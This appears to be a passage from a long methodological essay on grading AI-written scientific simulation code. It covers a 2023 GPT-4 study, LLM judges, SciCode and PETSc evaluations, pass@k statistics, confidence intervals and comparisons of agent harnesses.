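| Insufficient | `solver.stop_sim_time = np.inf` | The simulation has no finite end time |

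The last line is valid code, but GPT-4 had also set the other two stopping limits to infinity, so the simulation would never end. A finite value for any of the three would have fixed it.

An error count gives a trivial slip the same weight as a fatal one. In the solution with the unused parameter, the next line set up a diffusion equation when the problem was about waves. The unused parameter and the wrong equation each added one to the count. The two authors therefore also gave every solution an overall grade of Fail, Pass- or Pass+, as they might for a doctoral student's exam. This grade depended mainly on whether the solution dealt with the essential physics.

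They found that 70 to 90% of the lines had none of the four errors, yet no solution was fully satisfactory. These results are consistent because a solution typically had 25 to 50 lines. If 90% of lines were sound and errors occurred at random, only about 1.5% of 40-line programs would be error-free (0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015).

About 40% of the solutions earned a passing grade. The rate was 36% for REBOUND, 40% for both Dedalus and MESA, and 80% for the five SciPy problems. The overall figure in the published summary is 0.49, but it weights each package equally, so the five SciPy problems count as much as the 20 Dedalus problems. Weighting by the number of problems gives about 43%.

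The published error averages also need care, because they probably leave out solutions with no error of the type being counted. The average for physics errors in Dedalus solutions is 2.59, which is impossible for whole-number counts across 20 solutions but fits 44 errors in 17 solutions.

### What GPT-4 kept getting wrong

Several faults recurred across the packages:

- GPT-4 converted units incorrectly or confused physical units with a package's internal ones.
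- It invented functions and settings with plausible names, and mixed features from different versions of a package.
- It chose stopping times and parameter ranges without a physical reason, and had no reliable way to recognise a steady state.
- It used approximate equations outside the conditions in which they hold.

Some of these faults let the model skip the hard part of the problem. Asked when a star of about 30 solar masses would start burning carbon, GPT-4 wrote a MESA setting called `stop_at_carbon_burning` and took the stopping time as the answer. MESA has no such setting, so the solution failed. An acceptable solution would have programmed the condition in Fortran or searched the finished simulation for the moment when carbon burning began.

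One REBOUND solution earned a Pass- despite a unit error. The problem asks how large a planet with Earth's density, orbiting somewhere between Jupiter and Neptune, could be before it made the orbit of the asteroid Vesta unstable. GPT-4 calculated the planet's mass as (4/3)πr³ × 5.52, with r in Earth radii, and treated the result as a number of Earth masses. But 5.52 is Earth's density in grams per cubic centimetre, so the formula gives a planet the size of Earth 23 Earth masses instead of one. Because mass grows with the cube of the radius, that mistake alone would make the maximum radius too small by a factor of almost three.

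The authors noticed the unit error and called the stability test poor but acceptable. The test is worse than that, because it can reject a stable orbit. The program calls Vesta's orbit unstable if its distances from the Sun at the start and at the end differ by more than 10%. Vesta's orbit is slightly elongated, so this distance normally varies by about 20% between its closest and farthest points, and the result can depend on where Vesta is in its orbit at those two times.

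These results are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4 couldn't run its code. An agent that can run its code would quickly discover that a function doesn't exist. But a poor definition of stability causes no error message, so reviewers still have to look for that kind of fault.

### What the graders could have learned by running the code

Ali-Dib and Menou did not systematically run the solutions. They reasoned that one small coding error could stop an otherwise good solution from working, and they expected most of the programs to produce no usable output. That is a fair reason not to grade by execution alone, but running the programs would still have helped them.

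Their printed example of a Pass+ solution is for the diffusion problem discussed earlier, which asks when a hump's peak falls to a tenth of its initial height. GPT-4's program insulates both ends, which matches the authors' reading of "outflow". With insulated ends, the peak never gets that low, so the program would run until its 30-minute limit without finding an answer.

It might not even get that far, because GPT-4 stored the starting hump in a new variable, whereas the authors' sample program writes it into the solver's state. The solver therefore probably starts from zero everywhere. If so, the peak is below the target after the first step, at t = 0.001. A reviewer would have known from either result that something was wrong.

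The SciPy problems have a deeper fault. They use the Lorenz system,

dx/dt = 10(y − x), dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z,

and all five start on the z axis, where x and y are both zero. There the first two rates are zero, so the system never leaves the axis and z simply shrinks. One problem starts two copies at z = 25 and z = 23 and asks when they will be more than 20 apart. They start 2 apart and only get closer. The other four ask when the system will cross a plane that it never leaves, or which settings make it cross soonest.

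The authors marked down one of GPT-4's solutions because, they wrote, it should have started from [0, 0, 25]. Running a program from that point would have shown that the question had no answer of the kind they expected. Yet this group of problems had the highest pass rate, 80%, so that rate is weak evidence of whether GPT-4 could solve them.

### Agreement between reviewers

Ali-Dib designed and graded the REBOUND and MESA problems, and Menou did the same for Dedalus and SciPy. A person who writes a problem usually has a particular solution in mind, and may forgive or overlook a mistake that matches their own assumptions. To check their consistency, each author reviewed four solutions to the other's problems. They agreed on more than 90% of the categorised errors, and most of the differences were unnecessary lines that one of them had missed.

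Eight solutions are few, and the authors chose them instead of drawing them at random. The figure also concerns errors, not the Pass and Fail grades behind the 40%. And it is hard to interpret a percentage of agreement without knowing how much agreement chance alone would produce. Suppose that two reviewers each mark 80% of lines as sound but pick the lines at random. They would still agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

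κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Zero means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In this example, 90% agreement gives κ = 0.22/0.32 ≈ 0.69. Ali-Dib and Menou considered kappa but thought the simple percentage sufficient for their purposes.

Measures of agreement cannot reveal a mistake that both reviewers make. For example, both authors had looked over all the problems, but the five Lorenz questions still went into the study.

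Ali-Dib and Menou are open about most of these limitations. They describe their error counts as informed lower limits and acknowledge that their methods fall short of the usual standards in machine learning. Grading the 47 solutions took them about 10 hours, or 13 minutes each, while GPT-4 had written them all in about 15 minutes.

### How a passing grade became a success rate

Later writers have cited the 40% figure less carefully. In *Perceptual Self-Reflection in Agentic Physics Simulation Code Generation*, Shende and Camburn (February 2026) cited the study as finding an "approximately 40% success rate". Most readers would take that to mean that 40% of the programs gave correct answers. The original claim was that about 40% could plausibly barely pass an exam, and the Vesta program was one of those that passed despite giving a wrong answer.

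The same paper gives 7.7% as the best success rate on SciCode, where a program has to pass numerical tests. Much of the difference between that figure and GPT-4's 40% or so on the 2023 problems could come from the grading. A longer description of the GPT-4 result, such as "About 40% received a passing grade from the problem's author, who usually hadn't run the code", would keep readers from concluding that GPT-4 did five times as well on those problems as a later model did on SciCode.

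### Replacing the expert with a language model

Reading every program that *PDEAgent-Bench* graded automatically would take about 2,500 hours at 13 minutes each. Many researchers therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that grades or classifies another model's work. It can comment on anything an expert could, but its comments may be wrong.

Research on ordinary code shows that the wording of the request can easily change a model's verdict. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models short Python programs, half correct and half with a known bug, and asked whether each program met its description. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o rejected 36% of the correct programs when it only had to answer yes or no, 74% when it also had to explain its answer, and 88% when it had to explain its answer and suggest a fix. Across the same three prompts, the share of faulty programs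 it accepted fell from 4% to almost zero.

Nearly half of the mistaken rejections rested on a general claim that the program's logic was wrong, often without an example of an input that would make it fail. In another 14%, the judge invented a requirement. GPT-4o is an old model, and the effect was weaker in some of the others. On another set of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rejections of correct code rose from 26% to 36%. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of LLM judges in software engineering, similarly concludes from earlier research that the judges match human preferences reasonably well on average, but that their decisions change with the model, the format of the task and the prompt.

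### An audit of SciCode programs

The best evidence on scientific code comes from *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, published in November 2026 by the independent researcher Zhaohe Dong. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the programs, each meant to solve one step of a SciCode problem. Dong used 150 programs that passed SciCode's tests and 81 that failed. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, received the description, the scientific background and the code, but no tests. It read each program eight times, and a program was flagged if any reading produced a serious objection.

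The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, flagged 87.7% of the faulty programs but also 68.7% of the correct ones. Some of its objections were that the code solved only one step of the problem, although Claude only had to write that step. Dong then named the step as the task, moved the description of the whole problem to the end as context, and told the judge not to expect the earlier functions. After these changes, the judge flagged 72.8% of the faulty programs and 36.0% of the correct ones in the same set.

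The detection rate means little by itself because a judge that flags every program detects every fault. Users need to know how many flags are justified and how many faulty programs the judge misses. Both depend on how common faults are. The last two columns of this table apply Dong's rates to an imaginary batch in which 20% of the programs are faulty.

| Task given to the judge | Readings | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | Share of flags that are justified | Share of approved programs that are faulty |
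|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole problem | 8 | 87.7% | 68.7% | 24% | 9% |
| One step | 8 | 72.8% | 36.0% | 34% | 10% |
| One step | 1 | 61.7% | 19.8% | 44% | 11% |

A single reading cuts the share of faulty programs from 20% to 11%. Seven more readings lower it by only about one percentage point and nearly double the number of correct programs that someone has to re-examine. The extra readings help little partly because the judge tends to flag the same programs again. If the readings were independent, eight would flag about 83% of the correct programs instead of 36%.

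Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse when it judged its own programs. When the task was a single step and Haiku read each program eight times, it flagged about 26% of the faulty programs and 18% of the correct ones. In the imaginary batch, 18% of the programs it approved would still be faulty, so its review would be almost worthless. Haiku may have done worse because it is a weaker reviewer than GPT-5.6 Terra, not because it favours its own programs.

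The threshold for flagging a program can matter as much as the choice of judge. In a separate experiment on general Python tasks, Dong applied two thresholds to the same readings by Claude Sonnet 4.6. When only serious objections counted, the model flagged about 4% of faulty programs and 3% of correct ones. When any objection counted, it flagged 59% of faulty programs and 34% of correct ones.

Faulty tests make both rates less accurate. SciCode's tests reject some correct solutions, as a later section describes, and those solutions are then counted among the "faulty" programs. If the judge rightly approves one, it counts as a missed fault. If 20 of the 81 "faulty" programs were in fact correct, and the judge flagged them as often as other correct programs, its true detection rate would be 85%, not 72.8%. Tests that are too lenient pass some faulty programs, and a justified objection to one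 of these counts as a false alarm. A sample of 20 flags on supposedly correct programs included real mismatches between the code and the description, but only language models rated the disputed cases, and the study did not establish how many of the flags were justified.

### Do the judges agree with experts?

Berman and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge whether other models had correctly explained why a solver was faulty. An expert in differential equations then graded 20 of the same explanations without seeing Gemini's verdicts. The expert and Gemini agreed in 19 cases on whether the explanation named at least one real defect, and in 18 on whether it made a false claim about the code. They would have agreed by chance in about 71% and 62% of cases, respectively, so kappa is 0.83 for the first question and 0.74 for the second.

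This is encouraging, but it involves only one expert and 20 cases. Gemini also had the correct version of each faulty solver, which a judge of new research code would not have, so it could find the defect by comparing the two.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) has a better design for this kind of check, although its judges grade scientific laws and not code. Five experts graded a sample of the judges' decisions without knowing the verdicts or which model had produced the answer. The researchers then compared how often the judges agreed with the experts to how often the experts agreed with each other. The judges' agreement fell within the experts' range. Without the rate of agreement among experts, readers couldn't tell whether, say, 80% agreement was due to a poor judge or to questions on which experts disagree.

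### Judging how a program uses a library

PETSc is a library with more than 6,000 functions for solving large systems of equations, often on many processors at once. Zhang, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc*, tested whether models use it as an expert would. Their framework puts each program through three stages:

1. Four gates check that the program compiles, runs, handles memory safely and follows PETSc's basic rules. A program that fails any of them scores zero.
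2. Two measurements score numerical accuracy and running time.
3. Eight assessments cover readability, style, documentation, choice of algorithm, choice of solver, good practice, error handling and readiness for parallel computing. A language model contributes to the first six, and fixed rules decide the last two.

One of the six problems shows why choosing a solver takes judgement. The Robertson equations describe chemical reactions that proceed at vastly different speeds. Equations like these are called stiff, and a simple time-stepping method has to take tiny steps throughout to stay stable. The prompt deliberately doesn't mention stiffness, but an expert would recognise it and choose an implicit method, which can take much longer steps.

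The framework's clearest example of a fault that tests miss is outdated error handling. Models often wrote correct programs that handled errors with `CHKERRQ`, which PETSc's developers replaced with `PetscCall` in 2022. Programs using either can pass a numerical test. But a text search is enough to find the old name, and Zhang and colleagues use a fixed rule for it. Of the 29 programs that passed the gates, 20 received the same low score of 0.30 for error handling.

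Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 each attempted the six problems three times, without running their code. They averaged 39.0, 38.9 and 32.6 points out of 100. Nearly half of the 54 programs scored zero because they failed to compile or crashed. On the programs that passed the gates, the models averaged 79 to 83 for code quality but no more than 67 for following PETSc's own conventions.

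The total score can hide a wrong answer. Correctness counts for 35% of the score, library conventions for 20%, and performance, code quality and suitability of the method for 15% each. A program that outputs useless numbers could therefore still score up to 65. In one run, Gemini's program for the Robertson equations scored 49.3. It was clean and readable, but inaccurate because its error settings were too loose. Zhang and colleagues also publish the category scores, and a scientist should look at those first.

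GPT-5.2 judged all the programs, including its own. To see whether this mattered, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 judge the same code from one run. The two judges' total scores differed by an average of 1.1 points across 12 programs. The language model determines only a little over a third of the total, so the difference on the part it judges is closer to three points. GPT-5.2 gave its own four programs about one point more than Claude did. Nearly all of that gap came from a single program, so there is no sign of strong favouritism.

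Two language models can agree and both be wrong, since both may give tidy code high scores and miss the same poor choice of solver. Zhang and colleagues haven't yet compared the judges with PETSc experts, and call this an important next step. Until someone does, the six scores that rely on a language model are useful for finding programs worth a closer look, but are weak evidence that an expert would approve of the code.

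### Why tests and review work better together

Dong also tested what each method catches when a report misstates a program's result. He or she took 74 correct SciCode programs and planted one fault in the report or records of each. In 49 cases, the report, results file and run log no longer all agreed, and an automatic comparison caught all 49. In the other 25, the same wrong number appeared everywhere, and the comparison caught none. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 23 of these, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case, it calculated a value of 1 where the report had 1,000.

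Rerunning the program caught 70 of the 74 faults. It missed the other four because the true answers were close to zero and the absolute tolerance was too loose. The judge also objected to 12 of the 74 reports without a planted fault, and eight of these objections were right because the reports contained unintended mistakes.

Reading the code can also expose programs that only appear to do the work. In *More with Less* (2026), a study of translating scientific code for parallel computers, a language model applied a stricter check to 999 programs and rejected 117 that the first check had accepted. The most common reason, in 31 cases, was placeholder code where the calculation should have been. Here, too, the evidence is a language model's judgment, which no expert confirmed.

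### A procedure for combining them

The following procedure draws on these results. It suits open problems best, but most of it also applies where a reference solution exists.

1. **Solve the problem before grading it.** The author should run at least one solution and write down which assumptions and answers are acceptable. This would have exposed the Lorenz problems.
2. **Run every program and keep the output.** A crash need not mean a failing grade, but the reviewer should know about it. If a trivial error stops the program, the reviewer can repair it, record the repair and look at what the rest of the code does.
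3. **Automate whatever a fixed rule can decide.** This includes comparisons with known solutions, boundary values, conserved quantities, outdated functions and obvious placeholders. Reviewers can then spend their time on the choice of physics and method.
4. **Give the reviewer exactly the task the model had.** Dong's results show what happens when a judge expects a whole solution and receives one step. The reviewer also needs the output, and should not know which model wrote the code.
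5. **Require evidence for each objection.** The reviewer should name the line and a test that would expose the fault. For a claim that the heated rod has insulated ends, the test is to print the temperature there. If a language model proposes a fix, the grader can follow a suggestion by Jin and Chen and run both versions. If both pass the same tests, the objection may be mistaken, or the tests may not reach the fault.
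6. **Measure the reviewers.** Two experts should independently grade a random sample, including some programs that they did not set the problems for. An LLM judge should grade the same sample, along with programs known to be correct and copies with planted bugs. The evaluator can then publish its detection rate, its false-alarm rate and its agreement with the experts.
7. **Investigate conflicts and publish both results.** When a program passes the tests but fails review, or the reverse, an expert should find out whether the program, the test or the reviewer is wrong. The test result and the review grade should stay separate, so that nobody can mistake a passing grade for a correct answer.

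The sixth step takes the most time, but it doesn't have to cover every program. At the pace of the 2023 study, two experts could each grade 50 programs in about 11 hours. If the LLM judge does well on that sample, it can sort the rest, and the experts need to read only the programs it flags and a random selection of those it approves.

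## Turning test results into scores

Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a correct program on one attempt and a faulty one on the next. A model's score therefore depends on how many attempts the evaluator counts and how many of them must succeed.

### One success, any success or every success

Suppose a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed. Evaluators use three scores, shown here with their values for n = 5, c = 3 and k = 3.

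| Score | What it estimates | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | Chance that one attempt succeeds | c/n | 60% |
| pass@k | Chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds | 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) | 100% |
| pass^k | Chance that all k attempts succeed | C(c, k)/C(n, k) | 10% |

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. In an example from Hamdi and colleagues, three of five attempts succeeded and two failed. The five attempts form ten different groups of three. Every group contains at least one success, so pass@3 is 100%. Only one group consists entirely of successes, so pass^3 is 10%.

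These estimates are rough for a single task. If the model's true chance of success is 60%, the true pass@3 is 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%, and the true pass^3 is 0.6³, or 21.6%. The formulas give these values on average over many sets of five attempts, but a single set can only give a pass^3 estimate of 0, 10, 40 or 100%. Evaluators therefore average over many tasks.

Two models with the same average pass@1 can have different pass@3 and pass^3 scores. A model that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 50% on all three. A model with a 50% chance of solving each task on every attempt also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@3 is 87.5% and its pass^3 is 12.5%.

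A scientist who will run the model once and use the result needs pass@1. Pass@k is useful to someone who can recognise a correct program, for example by comparing its output with an exact solution. As Hamdi and colleagues point out, pass@k doesn't measure whether the model can identify which of its attempts is correct. For a research question with no known answer, a high pass@3 may only mean that at least one of three conflicting programs is correct.

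Pass^k matters when a model does the same kind of job repeatedly and nobody checks each result. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, many models scored two to three times higher on pass@3 than on pass^3. The gap was smaller for one agent in the finite-element study, which scored 96.5% on pass@k and 77.1% on pass^k.

### Steps and whole problems

Tian and colleagues give each model two scores on SciCode. The subproblem score is the share of steps that pass their tests. The main-problem score is the share of problems in which every step passes.

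Under the all-or-nothing rule, the main-problem score depends on how the failed steps are distributed across problems. Suppose a benchmark has eight problems with four steps each, and a model fails eight of the 32 steps. Its subproblem score is 75%. Its main-problem score is 0% if it fails one step in every problem, but 75% if all eight failures are in two problems, because it solves the other six.

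Hu and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the original version of SciCode, leaving out one problem that has no unique answer. It passed 58.2% of the 287 subproblems. The 64 main problems have about 4.5 steps each, so if every step had an independent 58.2% chance of passing, a problem of average length would be solved with a probability of

0.582^4.5 ≈ 0.09.

That would be about six problems. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 15, or 23.4%.

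Part of the gap arises because the problems differ in length. Removing steps from a problem raises its expected score by more than adding the same number of steps lowers it. If half of the problems had one step and half had eight, the average would still be 4.5 steps, but the expected score would be (58.2% + 1.3%)/2, or about 30%. SciCode's lengths are less extreme, with a median of three steps and a maximum of 15. An even split between three-step and six-step problems would give only 12%.

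Failures also cluster within problems. GPT-5.6 Sol's 120 failed subproblems fell in 49 main problems, an average of 2.4 each. A wrong function can cause every later subproblem that calls it to fail, and a model that misunderstands the physics is likely to get several subproblems wrong. The amount of clustering differs between models, so a model that passes more subproblems can solve fewer main problems. On the original test, Kimi K3 passed the most subproblems, 60.3%, but solved 14 main problems, while Seed 2.1 Pro passed 51.9% and solved 17.

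The main-problem score is closer to what a scientist needs, because one wrong function usually makes the whole simulation wrong. But one faulty test can also cause a correct solution to the whole problem to be marked as failed. The subproblem score is less sensitive to faulty tests and shows progress on problems that no model can yet finish.

### How much a score could differ by chance

A different set of 64 problems, or a second run on the same ones, would probably have produced a somewhat different score. To estimate by how much, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's problems as a random sample from a much larger collection that its authors could have written. For a score p on n independent problems, the standard error is

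√(p(1 − p)/n),

and the usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. At a score of 80% on 64 problems, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/64) = 0.05, so the interval is about plus or minus 10 points. It accounts for luck both in which problems were included and in how the model happened to answer them. It can't correct for the deliberate way in which SciCode's authors selected their problems.

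This formula works poorly for small benchmarks and extreme scores. It gives an error of zero for a model that solves none of 65 problems. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the formula on simulated results and found that, with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval for zero out of 65 runs from 0 to 5.6%.

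On the corrected SciCode, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 59 of 64 problems (92.2%) and GPT-5.5 solved 58 (90.6%). The Wilson interval for the higher score runs from 83% to 97%.

**Paired comparison.** When two models attempt the same problems, comparing their separate intervals wastes information. A paired comparison uses only the problems that one model solves and the other fails, because the rest don't help to show which model is better. If the models were equally good, each would have a 50% chance of being the one that solved any such problem.

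Suppose that one model solves 48 problems and the other solves 40. If the first solves everything that the second does, all eight disagreements favour the first, which would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If instead the first solves 16 that the second misses, and the second solves eight that the first misses, a lead of at least eight in either direction would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The scores are the same in both cases, so evaluators need to publish results for each problem as well as totals.

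With one run per model on 64 problems, a lead must be at least six problems, or 9.4 points, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A five-problem lead is too small even if the leading model solves every problem the other solves. GPT-5.6 Sol's one-problem lead is therefore not significant, nor is Claude Opus 4.8's four-problem lead over Gemini 3.5 Flash without background.

**Repeated runs.** Pairing reduces the effect of the choice of problems. Repeated runs reduce the effect of variation between a model's own attempts, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls prediction noise. Miller calculates that if a model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across problems, two runs per problem cut the variance of its average score by a third compared with a single run, and four cut it by half. More runs can't cut it by more than two-thirds.

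On 64 problems, such a model's interval would be plus or minus 12 points with one run and about 9 with four, and no number of runs would bring it below 7. Treating four runs of 64 problems as 256 separate problems would wrongly give plus or minus 6. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticises the common practice of reporting only pass@1, often from a single run. Hu and colleagues took nearly all their scores from single runs, and they warn against reading much into small differences.

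**Clustered errors.** SciCode's 287 subproblems seem to offer more precision than its 64 main problems. For GPT-5.6 Sol's 58.2%, the simple formula gives plus or minus 5.7 points. But steps from the same problem tend to pass or fail together, so each extra step adds less information than a new problem would. To allow for this, the evaluator can multiply the standard error by

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. With 4.5 steps per problem and an assumed ρ of 0.3, the interval widens to plus or minus 8 points. With ρ = 1, it is plus or minus 12, the same as for 64 single questions.

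On DROP, a reading benchmark with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the simple one. Problems that share a template have a similar effect. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew sets of 100 school mathematics problems. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten.

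Some groupings don't add uncertainty. Qiu also grouped problems by subject and difficulty, and found that the simple intervals were wide enough as long as the mix of problems stayed fixed. By the same reasoning, the large differences between equations in *PDEAgent-Bench* don't make its scores less precise for that mix of equations, but they do matter when someone uses a score to predict how a model will do on equations outside the benchmark.

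The finite-element results from Hamdi and colleagues include both repeated runs and related tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest score, 87.1%, with 74 successes in 85 attempts, five at each of 17 tasks. Several tasks are versions of the same problem with different helper functions, so there are only 11 different problems. If all 85 attempts were independent, the confidence interval would be plus or minus 7 points. If the five attempts at each task always had the same result, it would be about plus or minus 16 points, and allowing for the related tasks would widen it further. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each had 70 successes, so the evidence that Claude Fable 5.1 is better at such tasks is weak.

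Detecting small differences requires much larger benchmarks. In Miller's example, an evaluator needs about 970 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference.

### Why published SciCode scores disagree

A score also depends on the settings. The 2024 paper by Tian and colleagues reports four SciCode scores for GPT-4o, ranging from 1.5% for main problems without scientific background to 35.4% for subproblems with it. "GPT-4o's SciCode score" could therefore mean any of the four.

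Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, includes the background and scores subproblems, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The research group Epoch AI republishes those scores, so its chart isn't a second measurement. Berkeley Lab also includes the background but scores main problems. HAL, an agent leaderboard at Princeton University, compares agents in several harnesses, including *Scicode Tool Calling Agent*, with a "zero-shot" agent. HAL doesn't state whether the agents receive the background. Its scores are consistent with counting main problems, since nearly all are whole multiples of 1/65.

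| Source | Background | Unit of scoring | Agents | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, main results | No | Both | No | 4.6% of main problems, 26.0% of subproblems (2024) |
| Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI | Yes | Subproblems | No | 60% (July 2026) |
| Berkeley Lab | Yes | Main problems | None mentioned | 26.2% (February 2026) |
| HAL | Not stated | Main problems | Yes | 9.2% (2025 models) |

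Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59% in Artificial Analysis's test and 26.2% in Berkeley Lab's. Both gave the model the background, and the difference between scoring steps and scoring whole problems is enough to explain a gap this large.

The comparison with HAL is harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.1 solved eight problems at Berkeley Lab and five on HAL, and the background, the harness or chance could each explain the difference. Results also vary within HAL. In three runs with different agents, o4-mini at its low reasoning setting solved six, four and three problems. The best result came from the zero-shot agent, which cost $1.74, while the other two runs cost $166 and $46. With only one run per agent, this is weak evidence that the more expensive agents perform worse, and no evidence that they perform better.

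Scores from one source can also change over time. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis raised its time limit for running each step from 60 to 300 seconds, because slow but correct programs had been failing, and regraded the results. A chart that mixes scores graded under both limits could show progress that came only from the longer limit. Artificial Analysis dropped SciCode from its main index in October 2026.

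SciCode's own *Leaderboard* ranks o1-preview first, with 7.7% of main problems solved. Shende and Camburn cited the same figure in 2026 as the best success rate, although other evaluators had by then published much higher scores under easier settings.

On subproblems with background, the best score rose from 35.4% in 2024 to 60% in 2026. This is a closer comparison than setting the 60% beside the 4.6% from 2024, which would make models look 13 times as good. It still isn't exact, because the time limits may have differed and faulty tests held down the scores in both years.

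## Testing agents that can run and revise their code

An agent can run its code, read the error messages and fix mistakes before submitting. This is closer to how scientists use these models, but the score then also depends on which tools the evaluator allows, how long the agent may work, what it must do before submitting and whether it can use the internet.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 45.9% of the software repair tasks in SWE-bench Pro with one harness and 55.4% with another.

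### One set of tasks in three settings

The most detailed comparison for scientific code is the finite element study by Hamdi and colleagues. Its 17 tasks include problems on metals that deform permanently, rubber-like solids, vibrating structures and bending plates. They are harder than the 33 introductory tasks in the first version of the benchmark, *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2025).

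Fifteen models made five attempts at each task in a single pass. Their success rates ranged from 32.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 87.1% for Claude Fable 5.1. Six of the models, not including Fable 5.1, then made five more attempts at each task in each of two harnesses, SimpleAgent and OpenHands. SimpleAgent is a minimal harness that Hamdi and colleagues wrote for the study, and OpenHands is general-purpose and open-source.

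| | SimpleAgent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Run Python, submit | Edit files, use the command line and a browser, plan, delegate to other agents |
| What carries over between steps | The conversation | The conversation and all files |
| Internet | Off | On |
| Condition for submitting | At least one run, and no error in the latest run | None beyond the agent's decision to finish |

Both harnesses allowed 200 steps, two hours and two million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. The agents could write at most 30,000 tokens per step, whereas the same models could write at least 128,000 in a single-pass response. The two settings therefore differ in output limits as well as in the ability to run code.

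### Gains, losses and exhausted budgets

Each cell in this table gives pass@3 (at least one success in three attempts), followed by pass^3 (three successes in three).

| Model | Single pass | SimpleAgent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.6 / 65.9 | 96.5 / 77.1 | 91.2 / 78.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.1 / 52.4 | 85.3 / 64.1 | 88.2 / 72.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 81.8 / 42.9 | 85.3 / 57.1 | 72.9 / 30.6 |
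| GLM-5.2 | 71.2 / 42.9 | 78.2 / 41.2 | 71.2 / 42.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.6 / 38.8 | 80.6 / 38.2 | 76.5 / 37.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.4 / 14.1 | 80.0 / 53.5 | 67.6 / 27.1 |

SimpleAgent raised pass@3 for all six models and pass^3 for four. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained the most, going from 28 to 56 successes in 85 attempts. It never solved the vibrating elastic bar problem in a single pass, but solved it in all five attempts with SimpleAgent. GPT-5.6 Luna gained ten points on pass@3 and nothing on pass^3, so running code gave it more occasional successes without making it more consistent. None of these agents quite matched Claude Fable 5.1, which reached 79.4% on pass^3 without running code.

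Across the 102 combinations of six models and 17 tasks, the number of successes with SimpleAgent rose in 41 and fell in 12. With OpenHands, it rose in 31 and fell in 18, including five where it fell to zero.

Many of these changes could be luck. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task, two sets of five attempts under identical conditions will give different counts about 75% of the time. But luck can't plausibly explain the largest falls. Kimi K3 solved one version of a task about a material separating along an interface in all five single-pass attempts. With OpenHands, it ran out of tokens all five times without submitting anything. GPT-5.6 Luna also fell from five successes to none on a task about a vibrating three-dimensional solid, but it finished every run and submitted wrong code each time.

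Token or time limits ended nine of the 510 SimpleAgent runs and 83 of the 510 OpenHands runs. Two more OpenHands runs ended without a submission. All 94 runs without a submission count as failures. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 account for 56 of them, so the budget affected some models far more than others.

A budget of two million tokens covers everything the model reads as well as what it writes, so an agent can use it up quickly. Suppose a harness sends 10,000 tokens of instructions with every step, resends the whole conversation, and adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation each time. The agent would run out of tokens after about 40 steps, well short of the 200-step limit.

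OpenHands moves ahead of SimpleAgent when only the runs that ended in a submission are counted. About 76% of its submissions were correct, compared with 71% for SimpleAgent. This comparison is biased toward OpenHands because the runs that ran out of budget were probably on harder tasks, but it suggests that a larger budget could change which harness scores higher. A scientist paying for the tokens may still prefer SimpleAgent. With Claude Opus 5, all 85 SimpleAgent runs cost $38.54 in total and 85.9% succeeded, while the OpenHands runs cost $74.15 and 84.7% succeeded.

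### How much of a difference is due to the harness

An evaluator can tell a harness effect from luck by running the same model in the same harness twice and seeing how much the results change. Liu and Han did this in *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) with seven models and three widely used harnesses, mostly on software repairs. On the 45 hardest repairs, changing the harness altered the outcome of about 13% of tasks, and repeating the run in the same harness also altered about 13%. Each harness came first for two models, and two harnesses tied on the seventh.

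They did find some large effects, but these depended on the model. The harness OpenCode trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model and led another harness by 14 points with a DeepSeek model. The Qwen deficit coincided with responses that hit the output limit, which OpenCode didn't ask the model to continue. For some models the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but for another it cost three to four times as much.

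Hamdi and colleagues did not repeat whole configurations in this way, though their five attempts per task reduce the effect of luck. The one-point gap between the harnesses for Claude Opus 5 is therefore not evidence that either harness is better. The gap of 18 runs out of 85 for DeepSeek V4 Flash is much harder to attribute to chance.

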